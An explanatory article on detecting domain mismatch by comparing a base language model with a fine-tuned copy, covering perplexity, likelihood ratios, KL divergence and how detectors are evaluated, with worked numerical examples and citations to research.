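# Detecting domain mismatch with a contrastive pair of language models

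## What is domain mismatch, and how can two language models reveal it?

Domain mismatch is a difference between the text a language system learned from and the text it now receives. In machine translation, a "domain" usually means text from a specific source that may differ from other text in topic, genre, style or level of formality (*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, 2017). Mismatch is common because the large text collections developers need for training often come from outside the field in which people want to use the system. One way to detect it is to take two language models, one a copy of the other with some extra training, and compare how well each predicts the incoming text.

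Domain mismatch occurs when, for example, a translation system trained mostly on web pages is used to translate instructions for patients leaving hospital. Clinicians who attempt a translation often turn informally to tools such as Google Translate, according to *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. At Seattle Children's Hospital, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, ran 34 real discharge instructions through a commercial neural translation system and had professional translators grade the output. The system translated "changes in sensation", an effect to expect after surgery, as "changes in poetry", and turned an instruction to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach, into one about a "test tube". The study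 compared languages, not domains, so it cannot show that unfamiliar text caused these errors. The graders found the machine's output less fluent than human work, but "changes in poetry" is a well-formed phrase, and a parent who reads no English has nothing to check it against. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, the translators who worked with Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) judged mistranslated or unexplained medical acronyms potentially harmful.

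The fluency comes from the decoder, the part of a neural translation system that writes the translation piece by piece. Each piece depends both on the encoded source sentence and on what the decoder has already written. Bogoychev and Chen (2021), in *The Highs and Lows of Simple Lexical Domain Adaptation Approaches*, trace bad out-of-domain translations partly to the decoder acting as a language model, which continues a plausible sentence in the target language even where the source gives it little usable guidance. In an example from *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, a neural system translated a German film subtitle meaning "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls". An older statistical system, also working outside its domain, produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously useless. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), human annotators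 found 35% of out-of-domain neural translations both fluent and inadequate in meaning, compared with 4% for statistical systems. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), about a third of out-of-domain translations were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with only 1–2% of in-domain ones.

Large language models translate much better than those systems did, but the pattern persists. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate twenty passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Experts scored the translations of his explanatory prose at about 95 out of 100. Translations of two passages from a book of drug recipes, in which over 40% of the vocabulary was rare in or missing from a large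 corpus of ancient Greek, averaged 34. Zainaldin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the recipes' distance from the models' training text. This inference seems reasonable, though they could not inspect the training data and used a mainly literary corpus as a substitute.

Readers have trouble catching such failures. In *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study of trust in machine translation, users reacted more strongly to clumsy language than to wrong meaning. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations were safe to pass on to a neighbour. The participants were better at confirming good translations than at spotting bad ones. A warning therefore has to be based on something other than how the output reads, and one candidate is the input.

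### How a language model scores text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* that a model can build any unfamiliar word from smaller tokens, down to single letters if necessary, so no input contains a token outside its vocabulary. A strange drug name therefore causes no error message. The model gives the name's tokens some probability, usually a low one.

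In the chapter *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example of a model predicting the word after "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the next word in the text is "all", the model's score for that token is 0.44.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product quickly becomes too small for a computer to represent as the text gets longer, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. In the example, it is −0.82 for "all" and −2.53 for "that". A log-probability is never above zero, and less probable tokens have more negative values.

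The cross-entropy of a text is the average of its log-probabilities with the minus sign dropped. Training a language model means adjusting it to make the cross-entropy of the training text as low as possible. Perplexity, the more familiar measure, is the exponential of the cross-entropy. Lower perplexity means the text was easier to predict.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language whose only words are red, blue and green. Suppose one model gives each word a probability of one third, whatever came before. On the text "red red red red blue", every token has a log-probability of −1.10, so the cross-entropy is 1.10 and the perplexity is 3, as expected for a random choice among three equally likely words. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each. Its log-probabilities are −0.22 for each red and −2.30 for the blue, which give a cross-entropy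 of 0.64 and a perplexity of 1.89. On "blue blue blue blue red", the first model still has a perplexity of 3, but the second model's rises to 6.6, so the ranking of the two models reverses.

The second model is better only on text like the text it was trained on, and the same holds for real language. Jurafsky and Martin compare simple models of Shakespeare with simple models of the *Wall Street Journal*. Both sources are in English, but the sentences the two sets of models generate have almost nothing in common, and a model of one source is almost useless for predicting the other.

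Developers can shift a language model towards a particular kind of text by fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on a smaller, more specialised body of text. Fine-tuning on court judgments, for instance, raises the probability of legal phrases. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, the probabilities of some other tokens must fall.

### How to judge a detector

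An out-of-domain detector scores each input, and a higher score means the input looks less like it belongs to the domain. To test a detector, researchers mix inputs from the domain with inputs from elsewhere and check whether the scores separate the two groups. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measure this separation in two ways that are common in the field.

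AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random out-of-domain input above a random in-domain one. Say two out-of-domain inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three in-domain inputs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes six possible pairings. The out-of-domain input has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector ranks inputs the wrong way round, which is bad news but still information. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a curve that plots the share of foreign inputs caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves.)

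AUROC describes the ranking as a whole, but someone who runs a detector has to pick one threshold. For that purpose, the false positive rate, which is the share of in-domain inputs that the detector wrongly flags, is more informative. It is meaningful only alongside the detection rate, because a detector that never flags anything has no false positives. The usual practice is to set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the out-of-domain inputs and report the false positive rate at that threshold, often abbreviated FPR95.

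Even a small false positive rate can be a burden when mismatch is rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 ordinary inputs and 100 foreign ones a day, and its detector catches 95% of the foreign inputs but also flags 5% of the ordinary ones. It will flag 95 foreign inputs and 500 ordinary ones, so about five in six alarms will be false. Neither measure reflects how rare foreign inputs are in actual use.

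### The contrastive pair

The obvious way to detect domain mismatch is to flag any text with high perplexity under a single language model, but this also flags text that is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to its domain. For example, no model can do much better than one chance in ten on each digit of a telephone number, so a message full of telephone numbers has high perplexity even when the message is ordinary.

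A contrastive pair of language models helps separate domain mismatch from text that is hard to predict for other reasons. The pair consists of a base model and an adapted model, which is a copy of the base model fine-tuned on another body of text. Both models score the same input, and the method uses the difference between their scores. Each model assigns a probability of roughly one in ten to each digit of a telephone number, so the difference is close to zero. The same is true of misprints, unusual surnames and anything else that is about equally improbable under both models. The remaining difference comes mainly from words and phrasing that are more typical of one body of training text than of the other.

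It matters that the second model is a copy of the first. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, and a fine-tuned copy normally keeps the original's vocabulary. It also shares the original's architecture and earlier training, so little other than the additional text could cause a difference in score.

The three-colour language shows how the subtraction behaves. Suppose the even-handed model is the base and the second model is a copy of it fine-tuned on a text full of red. On mostly red text, the copy's perplexity is 1.89 against the base model's 3, so fine-tuning improved its predictions. On mostly blue text it is 6.6 against 3, so fine-tuning made them worse. The difference shows which of two bodies of text an input resembles. Whether that resemblance is a reason to worry depends on which of the two is handled well by the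 deployed model, whose reliability is in question. Researchers have set up the pair in two opposite ways.

Chelba, Kazawa and colleagues (2020), in *Data Troubles in Sentence Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, used two language models to compare the training data of a deployed Google translation system with the text it was translating for users. They trained a base model on the source-language side of the system's training text, then fine-tuned a copy on sentences from web pages that users asked the system to translate. If the new sentences resemble the training text, the copy has little left to learn and the two models' perplexities stay close together. A large gain from fine-tuning signals mismatch, since the new text must then contain regularities that the training text lacked. The gain has to be measured on sentences held back from fine-tuning, because the copy may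 have memorised the ones it was trained on. The method requires a sample of the new text and the deployed system's training text, or something close to it.

Zhang and colleagues reverse the roles. Their adapted model is a large language model fine-tuned on the deployed model's own domain, and is often the deployed model itself. The base model is the general model it was fine-tuned from, and represents human language in general. For example, if a model is fine-tuned on legal documents, it should assign a new contract a higher probability than the base model does. The fine-tuning should raise a recipe's probability only slightly, and may well lower it, so here a small or negative gain signals mismatch. Operators don't need a sample of the foreign text, which is convenient because they seldom know in advance what text the model will receive. Anyone who has fine-tuned a publicly available model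 already has both models.

That convenience depends on Zhang and colleagues' stated assumption that foreign input will be meaningful human language, which a general model predicts tolerably well. A string of random characters is very improbable under both models, so the difference between their scores may not identify it as foreign. Chelba and colleagues' method depends instead on the sample used to adapt the model. A copy adapted to last month's requests may show no special gain on a kind of text that first arrives today.

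The log-probability difference is the adapted model's log-probability of a token minus the base model's, so it is positive when adaptation made the token more likely. A large positive value is a sign of mismatch if the adapted model was trained on newly arriving text, but a sign of a match if it was trained on the deployed model's own domain. Both papers subtract the adapted model's value from the base model's, so the signs in their formulas are reversed.

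## Why is one model's perplexity not enough?

A threshold on one model's perplexity wrongly flags in-domain text that is hard to predict and misses out-of-domain text that is easy to predict. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed detecting novel inputs by their low probability under a model. The reasoning seems sound, because a model's probabilities for all possible inputs add up to 1, and a model that gives high probability to inputs like its training data should have little left for anything else. The misses therefore surprised researchers in 2018.

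### Length, difficulty and simplicity

A text's probability depends on several things besides its domain. The simplest is length, since each further token lowers the total log-probability. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 20 on text from its own domain, or an average log-probability of −3.0 per token. A hundred-token document from that domain then has a total of about −300, while a ten-token message from another domain, with a perplexity of 1,000, has a total of about −69. The message is far more probable even though it fits the model's domain worse. Perplexity avoids this error because it uses the average per token.

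Even the average depends somewhat on length, because the first tokens of a text have little context before them. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexity of a few machine-written passages under the language model OLMo2-13B. A well-formed passage had the highest perplexity, which the paper attributes to an odd use of the word "carrot" and to the lack of context in short sentences.

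Some texts are also harder to predict than others that mean the same thing. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) gives the example of "Do you know how to play chess", which has a perplexity of 22, and "Can you play chess", which has 18. Formatting can matter far more than wording. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code. One model had a perplexity of 14 on a collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that covers overlapping material. They warn that such gaps can come from how the compilers of a collection processed the files rather than from the writing itself. A detector based on perplexity alone would flag the second collection as out of domain, and an operator might wrongly conclude that the model had never seen academic writing.

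Simple text causes the opposite error. The three-colour model that favours red typically generates texts that are about 80% red and have a perplexity of 1.89. The word "red" repeated a hundred times has a perplexity of only 1.25, yet if the model generated hundred-word texts at random, it would produce this one about twice in ten billion attempts. Each typical text is even less probable, but there are so many that together they account for nearly all the probability. An input can therefore be more probable than almost anything in the training data and still look nothing like that data.

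Real language models behave similarly. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, the passages with the lowest perplexities were one made up of repetitions and one with very simple words and sentences. Boilerplate also gets low perplexity, since any competent model can complete a stock phrase after its first few words.

### The likelihood paradox

Striking evidence comes from generative image models, which learn to assign a likelihood to any image much as a language model assigns a probability to any text. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one such model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. The model assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

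They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The model averaged 3.464 on CIFAR-10 photographs held back from training and 2.389 on the house numbers. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit doubles the likelihood. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, averaged 2.958 on new pictures from that set and 1.833 on MNIST's handwritten digits. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same reversal for both pairs of datasets.

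Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several easy explanations for the reversal. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few outliers did not cause it. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the reversal was present throughout training. However, it occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher likelihood.

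That asymmetry fits their explanation. They approximated the difference between the average log-likelihoods of two datasets that have the same average image. In simplified form:

difference ≈ ½ × curvature × (variance of the new images − variance of the training images)

The curvature describes how the log-likelihood bends around the average image, and is negative if the likelihood peaks there. If the new images also vary less than the training images, both factors are negative and the new images get the higher likelihood. House numbers do vary less. Their variance, summed over the pixels, is 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, close to its centre. Their approximation is crude, and they worked it out only for a restricted version of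 Glow. It predicts that moving every pixel closer to mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, and this is what they found. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension, although they look nothing like the training images.

Language models differ from Glow, so the formula does not carry over directly. But Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Under a technical condition, if such a model predicts even one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model predicts wrongly. The proof does not show how often people would encounter such sequences. In practice, raw likelihood has failed to pick out foreign newsgroup posts, and perplexity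 has been a poor guide to the quality of summaries.

### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, diagnosed this problem and found a remedy while working on bacteria. A program that identifies bacteria from their DNA can only recognise the classes in its training data, but by the estimates they cite, 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria not yet identified. The program therefore needs a way to recognise a sequence as new.

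Ren and colleagues' test imitates the order in which biologists discover bacteria. They trained on ten classes known before 2011, tuned the method on sixty classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and ran the final test on another sixty discovered after 2016. They cut the genomes into pieces of 250 letters, a usual length for sequencing machines, and trained a neural language model with a vocabulary of four tokens (A, C, G and T) to predict each letter from the letters before it. The model's likelihood separated the new classes from the known ones with an AUROC of 0.626, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

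The main cause was GC-content, the share of letters in a sequence that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and strongly affected the likelihood. A sequence from an unknown bacterium could get a high likelihood just because of its GC-content, even if it contained none of the patterns characteristic of the known classes.

Ren and colleagues treat every input as a mixture of background, which follows general statistics such as GC-content, and semantic content, which is specific to the domain. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood of the input is the product of their likelihoods, and the background can easily dominate. Nobody can neatly separate the two parts of a real sequence, so the method uses a second model that has learned only the background. Ren and colleagues trained this model, which has the same design as the first, on a copy of the training data with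 letters randomly replaced, usually 10–20% of them. The replacements destroy the domain-specific patterns but preserve much of the general statistics.

The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood under the first model divided by the likelihood under the background model:

score = log p(input) − log p₀(input)

Here p is the domain model and p₀ is the background model. If both capture the background equally well, its contribution to the score cancels out. Suppose both models assign a sequence from a new bacterium a log-likelihood of −255 for its background and −65 for its specific patterns. For a sequence from a known bacterium, both assign −280 for the background, but the domain model assigns −50 for the patterns and the background model assigns −65. By the domain model's log-likelihood alone, the new sequence looks more familiar, at −320 compared with −330.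 The score correctly ranks the known sequence higher, at 15 compared with 0.

In the genomics test, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.732. Ren and colleagues raised it to 0.755 by also penalising large weights in the background model, which discourages memorisation. At a threshold that detects 80% of foreign sequences, the false positive rate fell from 66% to 47%. This was the best result among the methods they compared, but the detector is still weak because it flags almost half of familiar sequences. New classes that were genetically close to a known class were harder to detect.

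The correction worked much better on images. With clothing as the domain and handwritten digits as the foreign input, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it rose from 0.095 to 0.931. For clothing and digits, the likelihood closely followed the number of black pixels, which make up the background of those images. These image pairs are probably an easy test, because digits and clothing have very little in common, whereas the new bacteria were often relatives of the known ones.

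Ren and colleagues suggest that text also divides into background and content, with frequent function words as the background, but they did not test this. They also needed some foreign examples to decide how much to damage the training data, though they report that simulated ones can work. The contrastive pair that Zhang and colleagues later used for text keeps the subtraction but needs no damaged data, because the general base model serves as the background model. Seldon's *Likelihood Ratios for Outlier Detection* documents a ready-made detector that trains both models, as in the original version, but includes a warning that a good threshold is often hard to find.

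A competing correction needs no second model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed the paradox to image complexity, which they measured by compressed file size. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was −0.90 or stronger. File size alone ranked house numbers against CIFAR-10 about as badly as the likelihood did (an AUROC of 0.077 compared with 0.083). Subtracting the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood raised the AUROC to 0.950 with Glow. A compression program implicitly assigns high probability to whatever it can store in few bits, so the corrected score is also a likelihood ratio, with a general-purpose compressor as the background model. The correction worked less well when the two datasets were alike. On CIFAR-100, which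 contains similar photographs of other objects, the AUROC was 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with another model.

### Single-model perplexity in 2026

Researchers still use one model's perplexity as a sign of mismatch, usually for whole datasets. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts how well a language model will score on a knowledge test after fine-tuning on a given dataset, so that developers can avoid wasted training runs. One of its 24 measurements is the dataset's average perplexity under a reference model, which the paper describes as tracking domain mismatch.

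They also tested a predictor based on the original model's perplexity alone. Its predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.92, but only 32.8% fell within three percentage points of them, compared with 95.1% for the full set of measurements. Perplexity is thus informative when averaged over a dataset, where the quirks of individual texts partly cancel out. A detector judging a single input can't average them out, and even a large dataset can have a misleading average if all its files share an unusual format.

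Perplexity can also mislead when people use it to decide which of two models suits a domain better. Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues (2026) developed cardiology language models in seven European languages and warn in *CardioLM* that perplexity might spuriously favour a general model over a specialised one. A general model may put most of its probability on one likely word, while a specialised model may spread its probability over several drugs or procedures that would all make sense in the same place. If the text contains that one word, the general model scores better, even though the specialised model may represent the field more faithfully. Also, most words in a medical letter are not medical, so overall perplexity mainly reflects ordinary vocabulary.

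Danu and colleagues offer this as a caution and did not measure the effect, but their Dutch results show how misleading a comparison can be. Because their models predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, they measured pseudo-perplexity, a variant computed by hiding each token in turn. On fictional cardiology records, a general Dutch model had a median of 12.7 and a model trained on Dutch hospital records had 44.7. On the medical terms alone, the figures were 55.4 and 65.2, so most of the general model's lead came from the other words. Differences in how the two models split words into tokens may also have contributed. When Danu and colleagues trained a copy of the hospital model further, mainly on cardiology and other medical text, its median fell to 9.8 on the whole records and 17.6 on the medical terms.

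## What does the difference between the two models measure?

The log-probability difference measures how much better the adapted model predicts a text than the base model does. Its average over many texts from one source equals how much closer fine-tuning moved the model to that source. A negative average means fine-tuning moved the model further away. The difference does not measure how far either model is from the source, which explains some of its blind spots.

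### From one token to a whole text

For each token, the calculation is a single subtraction:

log-probability difference = ln adapted(token) − ln base(token)

Here adapted(token) and base(token) are the probabilities that the two models give the token, given the tokens before it. Adding up the differences over a text gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average difference, which is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities:

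sum = ln [adapted(text) ÷ base(text)]

average = sum ÷ number of tokens = ln [base perplexity ÷ adapted perplexity]

The base model's perplexity is on top in the last formula because lower perplexity means better prediction.

A company might fine-tune a copy of a general model on contracts, then use both models to score the phrase "the parties hereto agree". The probabilities in this example are invented, and each word counts as one token.

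| Token | Base probability | Adapted probability | Ratio | Log-probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| parties | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.303 |
| hereto | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 | 3.912 |
| agree | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.693 |

The differences add up to about 7.13 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.) Equivalently, the four ratios multiply to 1,250, whose logarithm is 7.13, so the phrase is 1,250 times as probable under the adapted model as under the base model. The average difference is 1.78 nats per token. The phrase's total log-probability is −13.63 under the base model and −6.50 under the adapted model, so the perplexities are about 30.2 and 5.1. Their ratio is 5.95, and its logarithm is again 1.78.

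More than half of the sum comes from "hereto" and about a third from "parties", while "the" contributes only 3%. But "hereto" is the least probable of the four words under both models. It is therefore the strongest evidence that the phrase resembles a contract when the detector uses the difference between the models, but the strongest evidence that the phrase is out of domain when it uses only the adapted model's perplexity.

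Because of the logarithm, similar drops in perplexity can give very different log-probability differences. A fall from 30.2 to 5.1 and a fall from 1,025 to 1,000 are both about 25 points, but the average log-probability difference is 1.78 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

### Why the difficulty of the text cancels out

Every source of text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, such as the digits of telephone numbers. Entropy measures this. If D(x) is the true probability that a source D produces the text x, the entropy of D is the average of −ln D(x) over texts from D. A model M that does not match the source predicts its texts less well than the true probabilities would. The average loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

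KL(D, M) = average over texts from D of [ln D(x) − ln M(x)]

It is zero if M gives every text its true probability, and positive otherwise. Rearranging the definition splits a model's average log-probability into two parts:

average of ln M(x) = −entropy of D − KL(D, M)

This holds for the adapted model and for the base model. The entropy belongs to the source, so it is the same for both and disappears when one average is subtracted from the other:

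average difference = KL(D, base) − KL(D, adapted)

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this identity to explain why likelihood ratios often work where likelihood alone fails. D can be any source, including one that neither model was trained on.

The three-colour language makes the identity easy to check. The base model gives each colour a probability of one third, and the adapted model gives red 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each. The table shows five sources, with all figures in nats per word.

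| Source | Entropy | KL(D, base) | KL(D, adapted) | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% red, 10% blue, 10% green | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0 | +0.46 |
| 80% blue, 10% red, 10% green | 0.64 | 0.46 | 1.46 | −1.00 |
| One third of each | 1.10 | 0 | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Only red | 0 | 1.10 | 0.22 | +0.88 |
| 80% red, 20% blue | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.14 | +0.46 |

The base model already matched the evenly mixed source, and fine-tuning made the predictions worse. Developers call this forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measures it as a model's loss, or cross-entropy, on its original training text after fine-tuning. A rise in that loss is a negative average log-probability difference. Forgetting is usually a nuisance, but it lowers the scores of general text, which makes detection easier if the adapted model has learned the deployed model's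 own domain.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also propose that entropy explains the likelihood paradox. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles, so they probably have lower entropy, which raises the average log-likelihood. On this account, even a perfect model of the photographs could give the house numbers higher likelihoods. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an experiment that varied entropy directly, with the image model Glow trained on real images and random noise as the foreign input. As the noise became more spread out, and so higher in entropy, the AUROC of plain likelihood approached 1 on every dataset.

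Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame errors in the models instead. Nobody would expect the source of the CIFAR-10 photographs to produce a house number, even with unlimited samples, so a perfect model should give house numbers a probability of zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. If the two sources had nothing in common and the model were perfect, the KL divergence would be infinite, and the simplicity of the house-number images could not offset it.

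Both explanations support using a pair, though to different degrees. Taking the difference cancels the entropy exactly, but it cancels errors only if the two models share them. They plausibly share many errors when one model starts as a copy of the other, though fine-tuning can add new ones.

Even exact cancellation of the entropy does not guarantee the right ranking. In the table, the source that produces only red scores +0.88, higher than the +0.46 of the text that the adapted model matches perfectly. Monotonous text can therefore look more typical of a domain than the domain's own text. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give two conditions under which this should not happen. The adapted model must be a good model of the domain, and the foreign source must be roughly no further from the base model than the domain is. The all-red source breaks the second condition, since its divergence from the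 base model is 1.10 and the domain's is 0.46.

The identity is also about averages, and the scores of individual texts vary around them. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use a standard inequality to work out when an average ranking holds for most individual comparisons. If the difference between the scores of two random texts, one from each source, has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the scores fall in the expected order with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ². When μ is five times σ, that probability is at least 96%. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem apply the inequality to likelihood, but it holds for any score.

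### The most powerful test

A low probability under one model is a reasonable sign that an input is an outlier. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that recognising text from another source is a different task, because the other source may produce nothing that looks like an outlier. For example, the images of house numbers scored higher than the CIFAR-10 photographs. To tell the sources apart, a detector has to compare how probable the input is under each.

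Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that this comparison is the best possible test between two known sources. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate detects a larger share of foreign inputs than one that flags an input when this ratio exceeds a threshold:

likelihood ratio = foreign(x) ÷ domain(x)

A small example with four possible messages shows the advantage over a single model. Their probabilities are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% in the domain, and 10%, 10%, 75% and 5% in the foreign source. The operator will accept a false positive rate of 15%. A detector that flags whatever is improbable in the domain starts with the fourth message, which catches 5% of foreign inputs. It cannot add the third, because that would raise the false positive rate to 20%. The foreign-to-domain likelihood ratios are 0.2, 0.33, 5 and 1, so the ratio test starts with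 the third message and catches 75% of foreign inputs at a false positive rate of 15%.

Since the ratio test is best at every false positive rate, it also has the highest possible AUROC. It can still perform poorly in absolute terms. A message such as "Thank you for your help" could come from almost any domain, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no test can be error-free when two sources overlap. A better language model is also not necessarily a better detector, since they show that a model deliberately distorted to follow the ratio would detect foreign input better than a perfect model of the domain.

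The lemma's guarantee holds only if both probabilities are the true ones. A contrastive pair only estimates probabilities, and one of the models may estimate a different distribution from the one the lemma requires. In Zhang and colleagues' method, for example, the base model represents language in general, not the particular foreign text that will arrive. The lemma is then a good reason to try the ratio, but it doesn't prove that the pair will outperform other detectors. The lemma also applies to the sum of the token differences, not their average. Dividing by length changes how texts of different lengths rank, so using the average requires a practical reason.

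### A proxy for unknown text

The distribution of foreign text is usually unknown, so many detectors substitute another distribution, which Zhang and Wischik call an OOD proxy. The choice of proxy is an assumption about what foreign input looks like. Ren and colleagues used a model of randomly altered DNA, and Serrà and colleagues used a compression program.

Even a detector that uses only one model's likelihood has an implicit proxy for foreign input. Dividing the likelihood by a constant doesn't change how inputs are ranked, so thresholding it amounts to assuming that foreign input is spread evenly over all possible inputs, which for text means random strings of characters. Zhang and colleagues argue that a general language model is a better proxy because coherent language makes up only a small part of all possible strings. This seems right for a service whose users write in sentences.

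The choice of proxy also determines what counts as typical of a domain. Zhang and Wischik suggest defining a domain's distinctive content as the features that the proxy lacks. If the proxy is a base model that represents general English, "hereto" is distinctive of contracts. If the base model had been trained mainly on legal English, "hereto" would add little to the score, which would depend instead on whatever separates contracts from statutes and judgments.

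Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that practically any score does no better than guessing on some foreign sources, because a score reduces each input to one number and different inputs can share a number. In the last row of the colour table, for example, the source replaces every green with blue. Each model gives blue and green the same probability, so the pair's score depends only on how many words are red. The source therefore produces exactly the same spread of scores as the domain, and the AUROC is 0.5, even though a reader would notice at once that green is missing.

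Zhang and Wischik leave open how well a proxy chosen for one kind of foreign input works on other kinds. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, encountered this problem in images of road scenes. They pasted unfamiliar objects into the images and trained a classifier to tell them from familiar ones, which is another way to estimate a likelihood ratio. An ordinary classifier became overconfident on inputs unlike its training data. A version that also estimates its own uncertainty did consistently better on five benchmarks. The log-probability difference includes no such estimate, so two very poor predictions can produce the same score as two good ones.

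### From a ratio to odds

Even a high likelihood ratio may be weak evidence of mismatch if foreign text is rare. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after seeing the input = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

In the earlier example of a service that receives 10,000 ordinary inputs and 100 foreign ones a day, the prior odds that an input is foreign are 1 to 100. A likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the foreign source, or 4.6 nats, only brings the odds to even.

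The contract phrase had a ratio of 1,250 in favour of the adapted model. In Chelba and colleagues' method, the adapted model has been trained on newly arriving text, so this ratio raises the odds of mismatch to 12.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the adapted model has been trained on the deployed model's own domain, so the same ratio lowers the odds of mismatch to 1 to 125,000.

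These odds are correct only if both models' probabilities are correct. In a 200-token document with an average difference of 0.46 nats per token, the differences sum to 92 nats, a ratio of about 10^40. Nobody should be that certain about a document's source. Small errors in the models add up over 200 tokens just as evidence does, so in practice the ratio is more useful for ranking inputs than as literal odds.

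The prior odds don't affect ranking. As Hölle and colleagues note, they multiply every ratio by the same constant, so an operator can allow for them by moving the threshold. However, a threshold that suits one pair of models may not suit another. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) found that specialised legal, medical and accounting models all had lower perplexity on their own domains than general counterparts did. The gap tended to grow with model size in medicine and accounting, but showed no clear trend in law.

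### When a small difference is misleading

An average difference near zero means the two models are about equally far from the source. This suggests mismatch in Zhang and colleagues' method and is reassuring in Chelba and colleagues' method, but either reading can be wrong.

The difference between the two models is small when text is equally foreign to both. Suppose a batch of chemical notation has an average log-probability of −9.0 per token under the base model and −8.9 under the adapted model. Both perplexities are above 7,000, but the difference is only 0.1. If the models have the roles that Chelba and colleagues give them, this batch triggers no alarm if it arrives after the developers have adapted the copy, even if the deployed translation system has never processed such notation.

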